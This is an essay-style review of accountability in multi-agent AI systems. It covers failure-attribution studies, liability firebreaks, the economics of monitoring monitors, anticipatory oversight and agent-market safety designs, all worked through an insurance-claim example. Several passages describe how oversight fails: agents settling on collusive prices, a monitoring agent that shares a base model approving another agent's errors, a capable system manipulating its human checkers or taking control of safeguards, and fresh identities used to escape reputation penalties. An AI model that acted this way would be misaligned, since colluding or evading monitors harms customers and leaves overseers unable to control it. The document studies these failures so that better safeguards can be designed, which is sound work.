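Even a perfect record of who authorised each action doesn't show which agent made a mistake. Someone has to read the log to find that out, which is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The labelling took 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

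The experts were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. To test whether a mistake was decisive, one imagines replacing it with a correct action and letting the later steps follow from the correction. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. When there are several such mistakes, the earliest one counts:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z(\tau)=1,\ \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

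Here $\tau$ is the failed run, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. On logs from a more complex, hand-designed system, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

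Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them on logs from the same collection in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On the long, hand-crafted logs, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time. The best score for naming the right step was 39%, from the older Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which case Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on steps would be a single log.

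Better records also help. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 220 failures, including everything each agent received and what it produced. They hid parts of these records from an AI investigator to see how much its accuracy fell. In another test, they let the investigator re-run the system from a suspect step to check its diagnosis.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
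|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best scores | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best scores on short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best scores on long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The studies used different models and different selections of logs, so only the three results from Chen and colleagues are directly comparable. In those tests, the investigator knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores with full records fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. The auditor has the easier task because she already knows that the insurer should have refused the claim.

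Reid and colleagues treat missing records and hard-to-find steps as problems that better record-keeping can solve. The results only partly support this. With full records, the investigator identified the right step nearly twice as often, but still picked the wrong one about 70% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". Specialised methods haven't removed the difficulty either. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

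Zheng and colleagues think models encode more of the answer than they output. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. With one 7-billion-parameter model and the short logs, the classifier found the right step 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But the classifiers learned from labelled failures, so part of the gap may come from that training rather than from information already in the model.

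All these scores depend on what counts as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it. By that rule, the assessment agent caused the $4,200 payment, because its misreading was the earliest such error. If a later agent had the job of catching the error and failed to, Chen and colleagues blame that agent instead, which here is the monitoring agent. Both rules are reasonable, but one points to the insurer's own agent and the other to the vendor's. Like Alqithami's formula, both leave out the claims manager's limit and the vendor's choice of base model, which are not steps in the log.

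Experts disagree about which step in a log is the failing one, even when nobody gives them a rule. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 logs and differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper argues from this disagreement that earlier tests underrated the models by accepting only one answer. When the researchers drew several answers from each model, the answers matched the experts' various explanations well.

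That is a fair defence of the models as debugging tools. *DCFA* (2026), which presents another tracing method, argues for finding the decisive error because it is the most useful place to repair the system. An engineer given three plausible causes can fix them all, but such a list is much less useful to an insurer trying to recover its money from a vendor.

### Harm with no decisive step

Sometimes several faults combine. *AgentEval* (2026) tested a tracing method that identified the wrong root cause in 28% of cases. In 41% of those errors, independent faults had converged on a single step. Most of the wrong answers were within one step of the true cause, but in a delegation chain the neighbouring step may belong to another company.

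Other harms have no single decisive step. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace where several large retailers each let an agent set prices. The retailers don't tell their agents to collude, and the marketplace forbids it. But each agent learns that its rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. Customers would probably still overpay if any single price change were reversed. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such harm only to the participating agents as a group.

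Principal attribution can still succeed here, because the marketplace knows which retailer owns each agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance who is accountable for each role, system or control, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor. At the insurer, the claims manager might answer for the limit and the head of claims technology for the choice of monitoring agent. Each would have a decision to explain to the auditor, even if nobody agreed on which agent caused the payment.

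### Liability firebreaks, and who could pay

Tomašev and colleagues would assign liability between companies along the chain of contracts. Suppose the vendor's monitoring agent passes the job of interpreting the policy to a subcontractor's agent. The insurer has no contract with the subcontractor, so it claims its loss from the vendor. The vendor is liable even if the subcontractor was at fault, though it can try to recover the money from the subcontractor afterwards. To make this workable, the vendor's agent checks the subcontractor's work and signs a report on it, and the insurer checks the report instead of monitoring the subcontractor directly.

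This means the insurer doesn't have to show which of the other companies' agents failed. But the vendor may need to prove that the subcontractor's agent was at fault, and the best tools for that still often identify the wrong agent.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a very long chain, the user who started the task could not audit everyone at the far end. They propose a liability firebreak, a point fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for new authority. They compare accepting liability to insuring the user, and they want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. The proposal is untested as far as the literature shows, and *AIP* notes that it came without a protocol or an implementation.

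Suppose the insurer places a firebreak just before payment. If the orchestrator halts, the claims manager sees the claim and may notice that the leak was gradual. But halting for every ordinary claim would defeat the purpose of her $5,000 limit, so the orchestrator would usually have to accept liability instead.

An agent owns nothing, so saying that it "assumes" liability can only mean that some person or company has agreed to pay when it fails. The insurer's orchestrator could commit only the insurer, which would still bear the loss. A firebreak shifts the cost only where the chain reaches another company. If the insurer placed one at the monitoring agent, the vendor would pay the $4,200, provided it had agreed to those terms and had the money.

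Tomašev and colleagues deal with the second condition by requiring the agent's side to put a deposit in escrow, where neither party can spend it, before work starts. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent's side loses its deposit. This would protect the insurer against a vendor that can't or won't pay, but only up to the size of the deposit. The vendor would presumably raise its price to cover the cost of funding the deposit.

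Timing is a more serious weakness. The auditor finds the wrong payment months later, and if the period for challenges were 30 days, the vendor would already have its stake back. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate late discoveries, but the penalty they propose is a lower reputation score for the agent, which they expect would reduce the work it gets.

That penalty works only if the agent keeps its identity. Tomašev and colleagues' list of security threats includes a single party creating many identities to manipulate a reputation system. The vendor could retire monitoring agent 4 and register a replacement with a clean record the next morning. The lower score would affect the vendor only if it were attached to the agent's named owner.

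## The case that a human or organisation must always answer

People who hold that a human or an organisation must always answer for an AI agent point out that the agent has nothing to lose or pay with. It can produce an explanation on request. If the explanation is false, the insurer can retrain the agent or switch it off, but these are repairs that the insurer pays for. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm FKKS expects courts to take a similar view and ask whether the human or company that deployed an agent authorised what it did.

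That shows only that the agent can't answer for its mistake, not that someone else must. Nobody is accountable for a lightning strike, so defenders of this view must also explain why an agent's mistake is different.

### The choice to delegate

In *Agentic AI and Liability* (2026), Matthias Artzt, a lawyer at Deutsche Bank, and John deVadoss, an AI researcher, argue that a human or organisation must answer for an agent because it decided to put the agent to work. They compare an old trading program, which sells when the price passes a set level, with an agent that a company tells to optimise its procurement costs for the quarter. The agent decides for itself which suppliers to contact, what terms to propose and how hard to bargain, so the company has handed over "not just execution, but judgment". Artzt and deVadoss add that even a well-designed agent, in a complicated enough business, will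 do things its deployer cannot entirely foresee.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, treat that last point more as a reason to hold the deployer responsible than as an excuse. Once an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, they write, "legal duties should follow from that choice". They want the law to depend less on whether a human is nominally in the process and more on who delegated the authority.

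In the insurance case, nobody at the insurer decided to approve the $4,200 payment when it went out, but an investigator who asks who delegated the power to pay will immediately find the insurer, and soon after, the claims manager. On this view, an organisation takes on more duties when it removes the human from a step.

Artzt and deVadoss propose that organisations limit an agent's authority in advance and, where several parties are involved, allocate responsibility explicitly so that courts don't have to work it out afterwards. They would require human review above clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about essential interests such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Review would count only if the reviewer had the information, authority and time to stop an action before it did harm. The insurer couldn't meet that standard by assigning one clerk to review 12,000 steps a day.

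One difficulty is that principals rarely say exactly what they are authorising. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an agent's instructions are often, if not always, open to interpretation, so the agent must use discretion. The paper's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. If the agent does so by posting fake reviews, the user can say, perhaps sincerely, that they never meant that. The agent could have asked first, but every question takes up the user's time, and too many would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

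The natural reply is that the user knew the instruction was vague and chose it to avoid the work of writing a precise one, so the user seems a fair candidate to pay when the agent guesses wrong. This is persuasive for a business that deploys agents for profit, but less so for the policyholder who asks an assistant to get her floor paid for and has no idea what it might write on the form. The company that built the assistant knew far more about the risk than she did.

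*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal who picks an agent carelessly can be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking other agents, negligent supervision fits better. The principal's duty then changes from choosing well to supervising well, and supervision is the task that companies most want to hand to a monitoring agent. If they do, someone needs a reason to make sure that the monitoring agent does its job.

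### What a monitor has to lose

Economists have studied monitoring for half a century, mostly assuming that humans do it. Suppose that checking a transaction costs $10. Without the check, there is a 5% chance of a $1,000 harm, and the check prevents 80% of such harms. It therefore cuts the average loss from $50 to $10. Because the check saves $40 and costs $10, someone should do it.

Whether the monitor does it is another matter. Suppose nobody can see whether it checked. A flat fee won't help, because the monitor collects the fee either way. If it instead bears a share $s$ of any loss, checking saves it $40s$ dollars on average and costs it $10:

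$$40s\ge 10\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s\ge 0.25$$

A monitor that gets nothing extra for checking must bear at least 25% of the loss, or $250 each time the harm occurs. If it bears less, it does better by skipping the check and claiming to have done it.

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed an explanation for why firms have owners. When people produce something together and their contributions are hard to separate, each can slack at the others' expense, so the group benefits from having one person specialise in monitoring. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this person will monitor properly if they keep whatever remains after everyone else is paid. In the example, the owner-monitor bears 100% of the loss, so they would spend $10 to save $40.

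This argument was informal, and it relies on the monitor reporting honestly. Rahman (2010) points out in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* that if an owner's reports determine the workers' wages, the owner gains by reporting that they slacked. A vendor that kept a share of every insurance claim its monitoring agent blocked would have a similar reason to block valid claims.

Bengt Holmström, in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), doubts that watching is the owner's main job. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the problem of a team whose members can observe what the team produces but not one another's effort. Holmström proved that if the members divide exactly what they produce among themselves, no division gives every member a reason to make the efficient effort.

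The $10 check shows why. Suppose five companies in a delegation chain split all losses equally, and each has one such check to do against a separate $1,000 harm. Each check would reduce the group's expected losses by $40, but the company that pays for it would save only $8. So none of them checks, and each skipped check costs the group an expected $30.

Holmström's remedy is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the loss. If each of the five companies must pay $1,000 whenever any of the harms occurs, each saves $40 by checking. But together they now pay $5,000 for a $1,000 harm, so somebody outside the team has to collect the other $4,000. Rahman quotes Holmström's view that the principal's "primary role is to break the budget-balance constraint".

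The remedy assumes that everyone can verify the outcome and that team members care only about average gains and losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that the remedy generally fails when members dislike risk. Even if all five companies check faithfully, each harm still happens 1% of the time, so each company expects to pay $50 per round, four-fifths of it for harms in other companies' transactions. A small vendor might reasonably refuse to sign. Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the outcome is bad. This contract doesn't need an outsider, but a vendor's lawyers seem unlikely to accept it either.

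A monitor with enough at stake may still take a bribe. Jean Tirole studied this in an article published in 1986, using a three-level model of a principal, a supervisor and the agent whom the supervisor watches. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, had already argued that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model and distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment to the supervisor not to look.

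Suppose a bad report would cost the supervised side $600. It would pay up to $600 to suppress the report, so the principal has to make reporting worth at least that much to the supervisor, which can be expensive. The supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk, and *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes how a contract that prevents collusion has to balance giving the supervisor incentives with insuring them against risk. The model also assumes that the two sides can trust each other to keep a secret bargain, which makes collusion easier than it often is in practice.

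None of this helps much when monitoring takes effort and nobody can see whether the monitor has done it. David Rahman addresses this case in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the published version of his working paper. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he'll report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he won't look either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

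Rahman shows that versions of this contract work in a large class of cases, provided that some kind of monitoring, done at least occasionally, can detect the worker's misconduct. The monitor's own shortcuts need not all be detectable. An undetectable shortcut is, by definition, one that leads to the same reports as real monitoring whatever the worker does, so it catches the worker just as well. The contract therefore doesn't need an endless series of monitors for monitors.

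Rahman sets out the contract's weaknesses. As the planted tests become rarer, the reward for catching one has to grow without limit. The contract is also vulnerable to collusion, because whoever knows where the tests are can tell the monitor. But Rahman refutes the idea that a monitor must own the firm. Bob owns nothing, but he checks because Ann plants the tests, keeps them secret and pays him according to the result. The arrangement therefore still needs someone in Ann's role.

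*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of monitors who watch other monitors. It assumes that they have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can bargain away a punishment. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded. Real people do have ethical motives, so this is a worst case. Still, it counts heavily against the idea that another layer of supervision can make up for the lack of anyone with enough to lose.

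### When the monitor is software

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the economists' vocabulary of delegation but drop the assumption that an agent has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives. They focus instead on misalignment and drift, in which an agent may have picked up dispositions that depart from what the principal wants. A monitoring agent doesn't skip a check to avoid work, so paying it more wouldn't help.

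However, somebody chose the agent's model, its thresholds and how much computing it may use, and that person or organisation responds to incentives in the ordinary way. At the insurer's 600 claims a day, a $10 check on every claim costs $6,000 and prevents $24,000 in losses. A vendor that pays for the computing and bears none of the losses is $6,000 a day better off if the agent stops checking, and it can save most of that by switching to a cheap model that passes nearly everything. If it bore 25% of the losses, it would break even on the checks. The insurer also has reasons to check less, because checks delay payments and raise false alarms, and a manager whose bonus depends on quick payments may want the thresholds loosened.

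Rahman's planted tests carry over rather well to AI agents, with one change. If a waiter robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting it. The theory avoids this problem because workers under the contract do as they are told, so the monitor only ever sees misconduct that the owner ordered. AI agents, however, make mistakes that nobody ordered. The insurer should therefore tie the vendor's pay to results only on claims whose right answer it already knows, and mix these with the other claims so that the vendor can't pick them out.

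Suppose 1 claim in 20 is an invalid claim planted by the insurer, and the monitoring agent catches 80% of these if it checks properly. To make a $10 check worthwhile for the vendor, the bonus for each catch must be at least $250, because $0.05\times0.8\times\$250=\$10$. If only 1 claim in 100 is a plant, the bonus rises to $1,250. The insurer would also have to plant valid claims and deduct money when the agent blocks them. Otherwise the vendor could collect every bonus by flagging every claim.

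Tirole's worry that a monitor will collude with the agent it monitors changes more when both are AI agents. One vendor may supply both, which gives it a reason to keep the monitoring agent's reports mild. But if the two agents share a base model, the monitoring agent can also approve the assessment agent's misreading without any agreement between them, which looks like collusion from the outside. A larger reward for reporting errors can't fix this directly, because the monitoring agent hasn't detected the error. It can give the vendor a reason to switch to a different base model, if the vendor expects someone to find the errors.

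Rare disasters are the hardest case. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 and the $10 check still stops 80% of it, the vendor must stand to lose $125,000 each time the harm occurs for the check to be worthwhile. A vendor with $50,000 in the bank can't lose that much, whatever its contract promises. It therefore has too little reason to check, which is a practical form of Strulovici's bound.

The economics therefore supports part of the view. A person or company behind the software must have enough to lose and be able to improve the checks, but it need not be the deployer. Where the vendor controls the monitoring agent and the insurer can't see inside it, the vendor should probably bear most of the potential loss.

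### When nobody did anything wrong

Incentives affect future conduct, but a person who has already been harmed wants to know who answers for it, and sometimes everyone involved behaved reasonably. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. On the usual accounts, people are morally responsible only for what they could control and could have known about, and the operator of a learning machine may have lacked both that control and that knowledge.

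Suppose the insurer had used a different base model for its monitoring agent, tested it on the actual exclusions, set a cautious limit and sampled paid claims every month. The agents could still refuse a valid claim because an email contained an odd phrase that no test had covered. The policyholder would lose money, and nobody would be to blame. Anyone who says a human or organisation must *always* answer has to explain what answering means in this case.

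Baum and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They argue that a principal who can't watch an agent's every action has to do most of the overseeing before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The principal writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values that should guide it when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand control back to a human. Afterwards the principal reviews what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

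Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Each meeting it declines is easy to justify because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. She would never have endorsed that pattern, and no single refusal would have revealed it. Once she sees it, she can add her commitment to her students to the agenda. For the insurer, a useful entry might be a rule that any water claim with no clear starting date goes to a person, which would have stopped the $4,200 payment even if nobody had foreseen the misreading.

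The paper's main claim about responsibility is that when an agent acts on its own, setting its agenda, inspecting the results and revising the agenda are themselves the principal's duty, not just preparation for it. A surgeon's role gives her a duty to guard against harm from the operation. In the same way, someone who deploys an agent must guard against the harms that fall within her role. When harm occurs, the question is whether her agenda and inspections were adequate to that role, not whether she foresaw the particular message that went wrong.

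If they were inadequate, she is at fault in the ordinary way. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, the provider must answer. If everything was adequate and harm still occurred, she must answer for it but is not to blame. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require neither bad intent nor carelessness. People with standing, such as the neglected student, can demand her reasons. She might justify what happened, concede that it was wrong and offer an excuse, or only be able to apologise. The student keeps the right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

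The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to this kind of strictness. He argues that you are answerable for something only if you had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity with a harm they couldn't foresee. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The principal had no chance to react at the moment of harm, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that type, and taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons.

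This seems right about explanations. A policyholder whose valid claim was refused is owed an explanation even if the insurer was not at fault. But this view closes the gap by asking for less than many people want. Someone who has lost money may not care much for an explanation that assigns no blame, and Baum and colleagues say that compensation is a separate question, which their account makes easier to pursue but doesn't settle. A fully accountable principal must also be open to consequences, so a liability rule is needed in addition to the duty to explain that strict answerability creates.

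The account also demands a lot of the principal, who must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, read the agent's conduct against it and have revisions take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet these conditions. They think organisations should hold back high-risk deployments until they do. They also admit that a company could draw up agendas and carry out inspections only to satisfy regulators. They reply that the principal remains answerable whether or not she followed these procedures, which makes the pretence easier to identify but doesn't prevent it.

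### Many hands

So far this section has considered only one principal. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials should still be held to account for their own part. In the insurance case, the claims manager set the limit, the head of claims technology chose the monitoring agent, the vendor chose its base model and a provider trained that model. Each can truthfully say that the payment would have been harmless if someone else had done better.

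Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person responsible for a harm does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. If a principal and a provider both have to answer for a harm, each answers for all of it. That leaves too many people to ask rather than too few, which Baum and colleagues consider a manageable problem of deciding whom to ask first.

This works for explanations, because the vendor's account doesn't reduce what the insurer has to explain. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum. A policyholder who lost $4,200 is owed $4,200, and if five companies split the bill equally, each pays $840. Like the members of Holmström's team, each company then has only 20% at stake and no reason to spend $10 on a check. Society can hold all five fully answerable, but it can make all five pay in full only if someone collects more than the loss. The practical alternative is to concentrate the loss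 on a party that can help prevent it, which is a good argument for Artzt and deVadoss's demand that organisations allocate responsibility explicitly and in advance.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single principal who supervises one or more agents. They leave out systems in which agents negotiate jointly and deployments in which several people share the oversight. They also exclude cases where the principal is an institution, so the account fits the claims manager better than it fits the insurer. They say the method of oversight could handle several principals, but the analysis of responsibility is harder to extend because responsibility would be spread over several relationships between principals and agents, and over the interactions among the agents themselves.

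The argument uses a person's role to determine which harms she must guard against, and therefore what she must answer for. Extending it to institutions looks feasible, because an insurer has duties to its policyholders much as a supervisor has duties to her students. Extending it to interactions between agents is harder, because a harm that two agents produce together may fall outside both principals' roles.

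The insurer's agent and the claimant's agent understood the date field on the claim form differently, though neither broke its instructions. Under this view, the insurer can sensibly be held accountable, because it wrote the form and had the better chance to prevent the misunderstanding by defining the field. If the two agents had met as strangers in an open environment, with no shared form, neither principal would have had that chance. Each principal could still be required to answer for its own agent, but it is still unclear who would answer for what the two agents did together.

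## The case that supervision built into the system can replace a single responsible overseer

Both agents that mishandled the date on the claim form followed their instructions, and a supervisor who checked either one alone would have found nothing wrong. People who want to build supervision into the system start from cases like this. They argue that if harm comes from the way agents interact, someone or something has to watch the interaction, and that naming one person as the overseer doesn't help if that person can't see it.

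Jeremiah Bohr argues that governance rules designed for human decisions fail when important outcomes result from machines coordinating with each other. The rules then create what Bohr calls governance illusions, where an interface makes it look as if someone is in control while the agents coordinate in ways no one can effectively control. The claims manager might have a dashboard that shows 600 claims processed a day and a button to pause the system, but the dashboard wouldn't show her that two agents had interpreted a date differently.

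Bohr proposes coordination transparency instead of trying to restore central human control through better interfaces. It has four parts: logs of what agents send one another, live monitoring of how they coordinate, hooks for intervening while they run, and boundary conditions, which presumably limit what they may arrange among themselves. At the insurer, such a monitor might show that claims filed by agents describe leaks as sudden far more often than claims filed by people, a pattern no single claim would reveal.

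Somebody would still have to decide whether to stop the payments. Bohr wants the mechanism to preserve democratic accountability, so it seems to keep people involved but change what they watch and when they step in. It is unclear how much they could learn from the logs. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, describes transparency in such systems as still under-defined.

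Some sociologists go further and treat agency as a property of the whole arrangement. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that people and machines jointly produce responsible action in therapy that combines the two. *Agents Without Agency* also rejects the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual, though its target is the hype about autonomous AI. If agency is spread across an arrangement, accountability might seem to be as well.

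*Who Produces?*, a study of how AI changes managers' work, gives a good reason to resist that conclusion. A manager who hands a job to an employee adds a person who can be asked about it, but handing the job to an AI system moves the work without adding anyone who can exercise judgment, answer for the result or bear an obligation. The arrangement may well have produced the outcome, but it can't answer questions from someone who has lost money.

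### Rules for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more detailed design. Its five authors, all at Google DeepMind, include the three who later proposed liability firebreaks. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents, which they call patchwork AGI.

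Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and an orchestrator writes the summary. No agent could have produced the report alone, so testing each one before release wouldn't reveal what the group can do. The researchers say their framework is for large future networks of this kind rather than today's systems.

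*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes governing the market in which the agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev also led, classifies such markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable their boundaries are. *Distributional AGI Safety* favours a designed market with a partly permeable boundary, where monitored gates control everything that enters or leaves.

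Suppose the insurer's assessment agent goes to this market to buy an estimate of the damage to a floor. To enter the market, the estimating agent must have a cryptographic identity tied to its verified legal owner. It has registered as an estimator, a role that limits the data it can read and the tools it can use. Before taking high-consequence work, it puts up a stake. A smart contract, a program that releases payment when set conditions are met, checks the finished estimate. Ordinary code can't assess the quality of an estimate, so an "AI judge" reads it and returns a pass or a fail.

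A tamper-proof log records each step. If traffic between agents surges, automatic circuit breakers slow down particular agents or raise the cost of their transactions. In the worst case, the breakers pause all non-essential activity until the operators have classified the problem.

The design comes closest to doing without a human overseer in how it handles the stake, which is money put up by the agent's owner. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the estimating agent acted maliciously or negligently, the smart contract takes the stake and pays it to the harmed party or an insurance pool. Software detects the fault, judges it and imposes the penalty, but the owner still bears the loss.

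Tomašev and colleagues also try to correct the market's incentives. Safety checks take computing power and time, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay a premium for. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. An agent that adds near-duplicate entries to a shared database makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new.

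The argument for built-in supervision is that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable model. Regulators can read the agents' messages and transactions, but they struggle to inspect a model's internal reasoning. Eric Drexler, whose work on modular AI services the paper cites as a precedent, similarly argues that separating roles, acting in small steps and keeping systems transparent can make failures less catastrophic even when alignment techniques are imperfect. The argument is plausible for harms that are visible in messages and transactions, such as a surge in trading, but weaker for the claim form, where the messages looked normal and only their meaning differed.

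Market rules are the first of four layers. The second sets minimum safety standards for each agent, the third monitors the market as a whole, and the fourth is law, insurance and international coordination. Tomašev and colleagues say the system's robustness depends on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated. That is hard to ensure if the judges, monitors and traders run on a few base models.

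People would still have many roles in this design. Several independent bodies would employ certified human overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene, and a person would check agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an identified human or corporate owner. Tomašev and colleagues want an "unbroken chain of accountability" leading to a real-world entity. They would replace the single overseer with several layers of supervision, but no agent could enter the system without an accountable principal.

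The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its outputs. The registry, the logs and the circuit breakers all need some central administration, and if powerful people or the agents took control of it, they could switch off the safeguards or use them to cause harm. Somebody must therefore also hold the market's operator to account, and the paper does not settle how. It describes many of the measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice".

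### Peer oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a precise test for whether a way of dividing decisions leaves someone able to prevent every harm. Its first example has three factories beside three lakes. Each factory has one load of pollutant and must dump it in a lake it can reach. Factory 1 can reach lakes A and B, factory 2 can reach B and C, and factory 3 can reach A and C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish, and any dead fish count as the harm.

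An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point in the events that led to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. This definition follows the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined that principle in 1969 and constructed cases in which it fails, but it remains the most common starting point for formal work on responsibility.

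If the factories all choose at once, none of them is ever responsible. Whatever factory 1 does, the other two can both use lake C, and the same holds for the other factories with a different lake. If they choose in order and each sees the earlier choices, there are eight possible outcomes:

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Fish in A die | Factory 3 |
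| A | B | C | All fish survive | – |
| A | C | A | Fish in A die | Nobody |
| A | C | C | Fish in C die | Nobody |
| B | B | A | Fish in B die | Nobody |
| B | B | C | Fish in B die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | All fish survive | – |
| B | C | C | Fish in C die | Factory 3 |

Nobody is responsible in four of the six harmful paths. In one of them, factory 1 uses lake A and factory 2 uses lake C. Factory 3 can reach only those two lakes, so fish will die whatever it does. Factory 2 could not have guaranteed safety either, because if it had chosen lake B, factory 3 might still have chosen lake A. Many people would still blame factory 2 for leaving factory 3 no safe choice.

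If one company controls factories 2 and 3, it can always save the fish. When factory 1 uses A, the company can send its loads to B and C, and when factory 1 uses B, it can send them to C and A. The company is therefore responsible on all six harmful paths, which closes the responsibility gap. Neither of the other pairings would close it. If the company controlled factories 1 and 2, it could not stop factory 3 from spoiling either safe plan, and the same four paths would leave nobody responsible. If it controlled factories 1 and 3, factory 2 could make harm unavoidable before factory 3 acted.

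One responsible agent may not be enough if agents are unreliable. Mohsen and Naumov say an arrangement ensures *k*-oversight when at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their second example, one multinational company owns six factories that share three lakes. Each lake can safely take three loads and is within reach of four factories, so its fish die only if all four use it. A single AI agent that decides for all six factories can keep every lake safe by spreading the loads evenly, so it is responsible for any harm, but no other agent backs it up.

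The company therefore divides the work among three agents. The first decides for factories 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After three loads, either every lake holds one, and then no lake can reach four loads, or one lake holds two. Only two of the remaining factories can reach that lake, and different agents control them. The fish die only if both factories use the lake, so if that happens, each agent could have prevented it alone.

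Two agents would have been enough, one deciding for the first three factories and the other for the last three. Each could put one load in every lake, which would keep all the lakes safe whatever the other did.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that this holds in general. If any division of control ensures *k*-oversight, so does some division among exactly *k* agents. If harm is possible, fewer than *k* agents can't ensure it. By this measure, a company that wants two-oversight gains nothing by adding a third agent.

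Their proof also yields a method for finding the right division. It gives each point in the process a score. A harmful end scores 0 and a harmless end scores infinity. If the process never returns to an earlier point, the score of any other point $u$ comes to

$$m(u)=\min\Big\{\max_{v}\,m(v),\ \ 1+\min_{v}\,m(v)\Big\}$$

where $v$ ranges over the points that can come next. The score is roughly the number of separate wrong moves that stand between a point and unavoidable harm. If the process starts at a score of at least $k$, then $k$-oversight is possible. Otherwise no division of control can achieve it.

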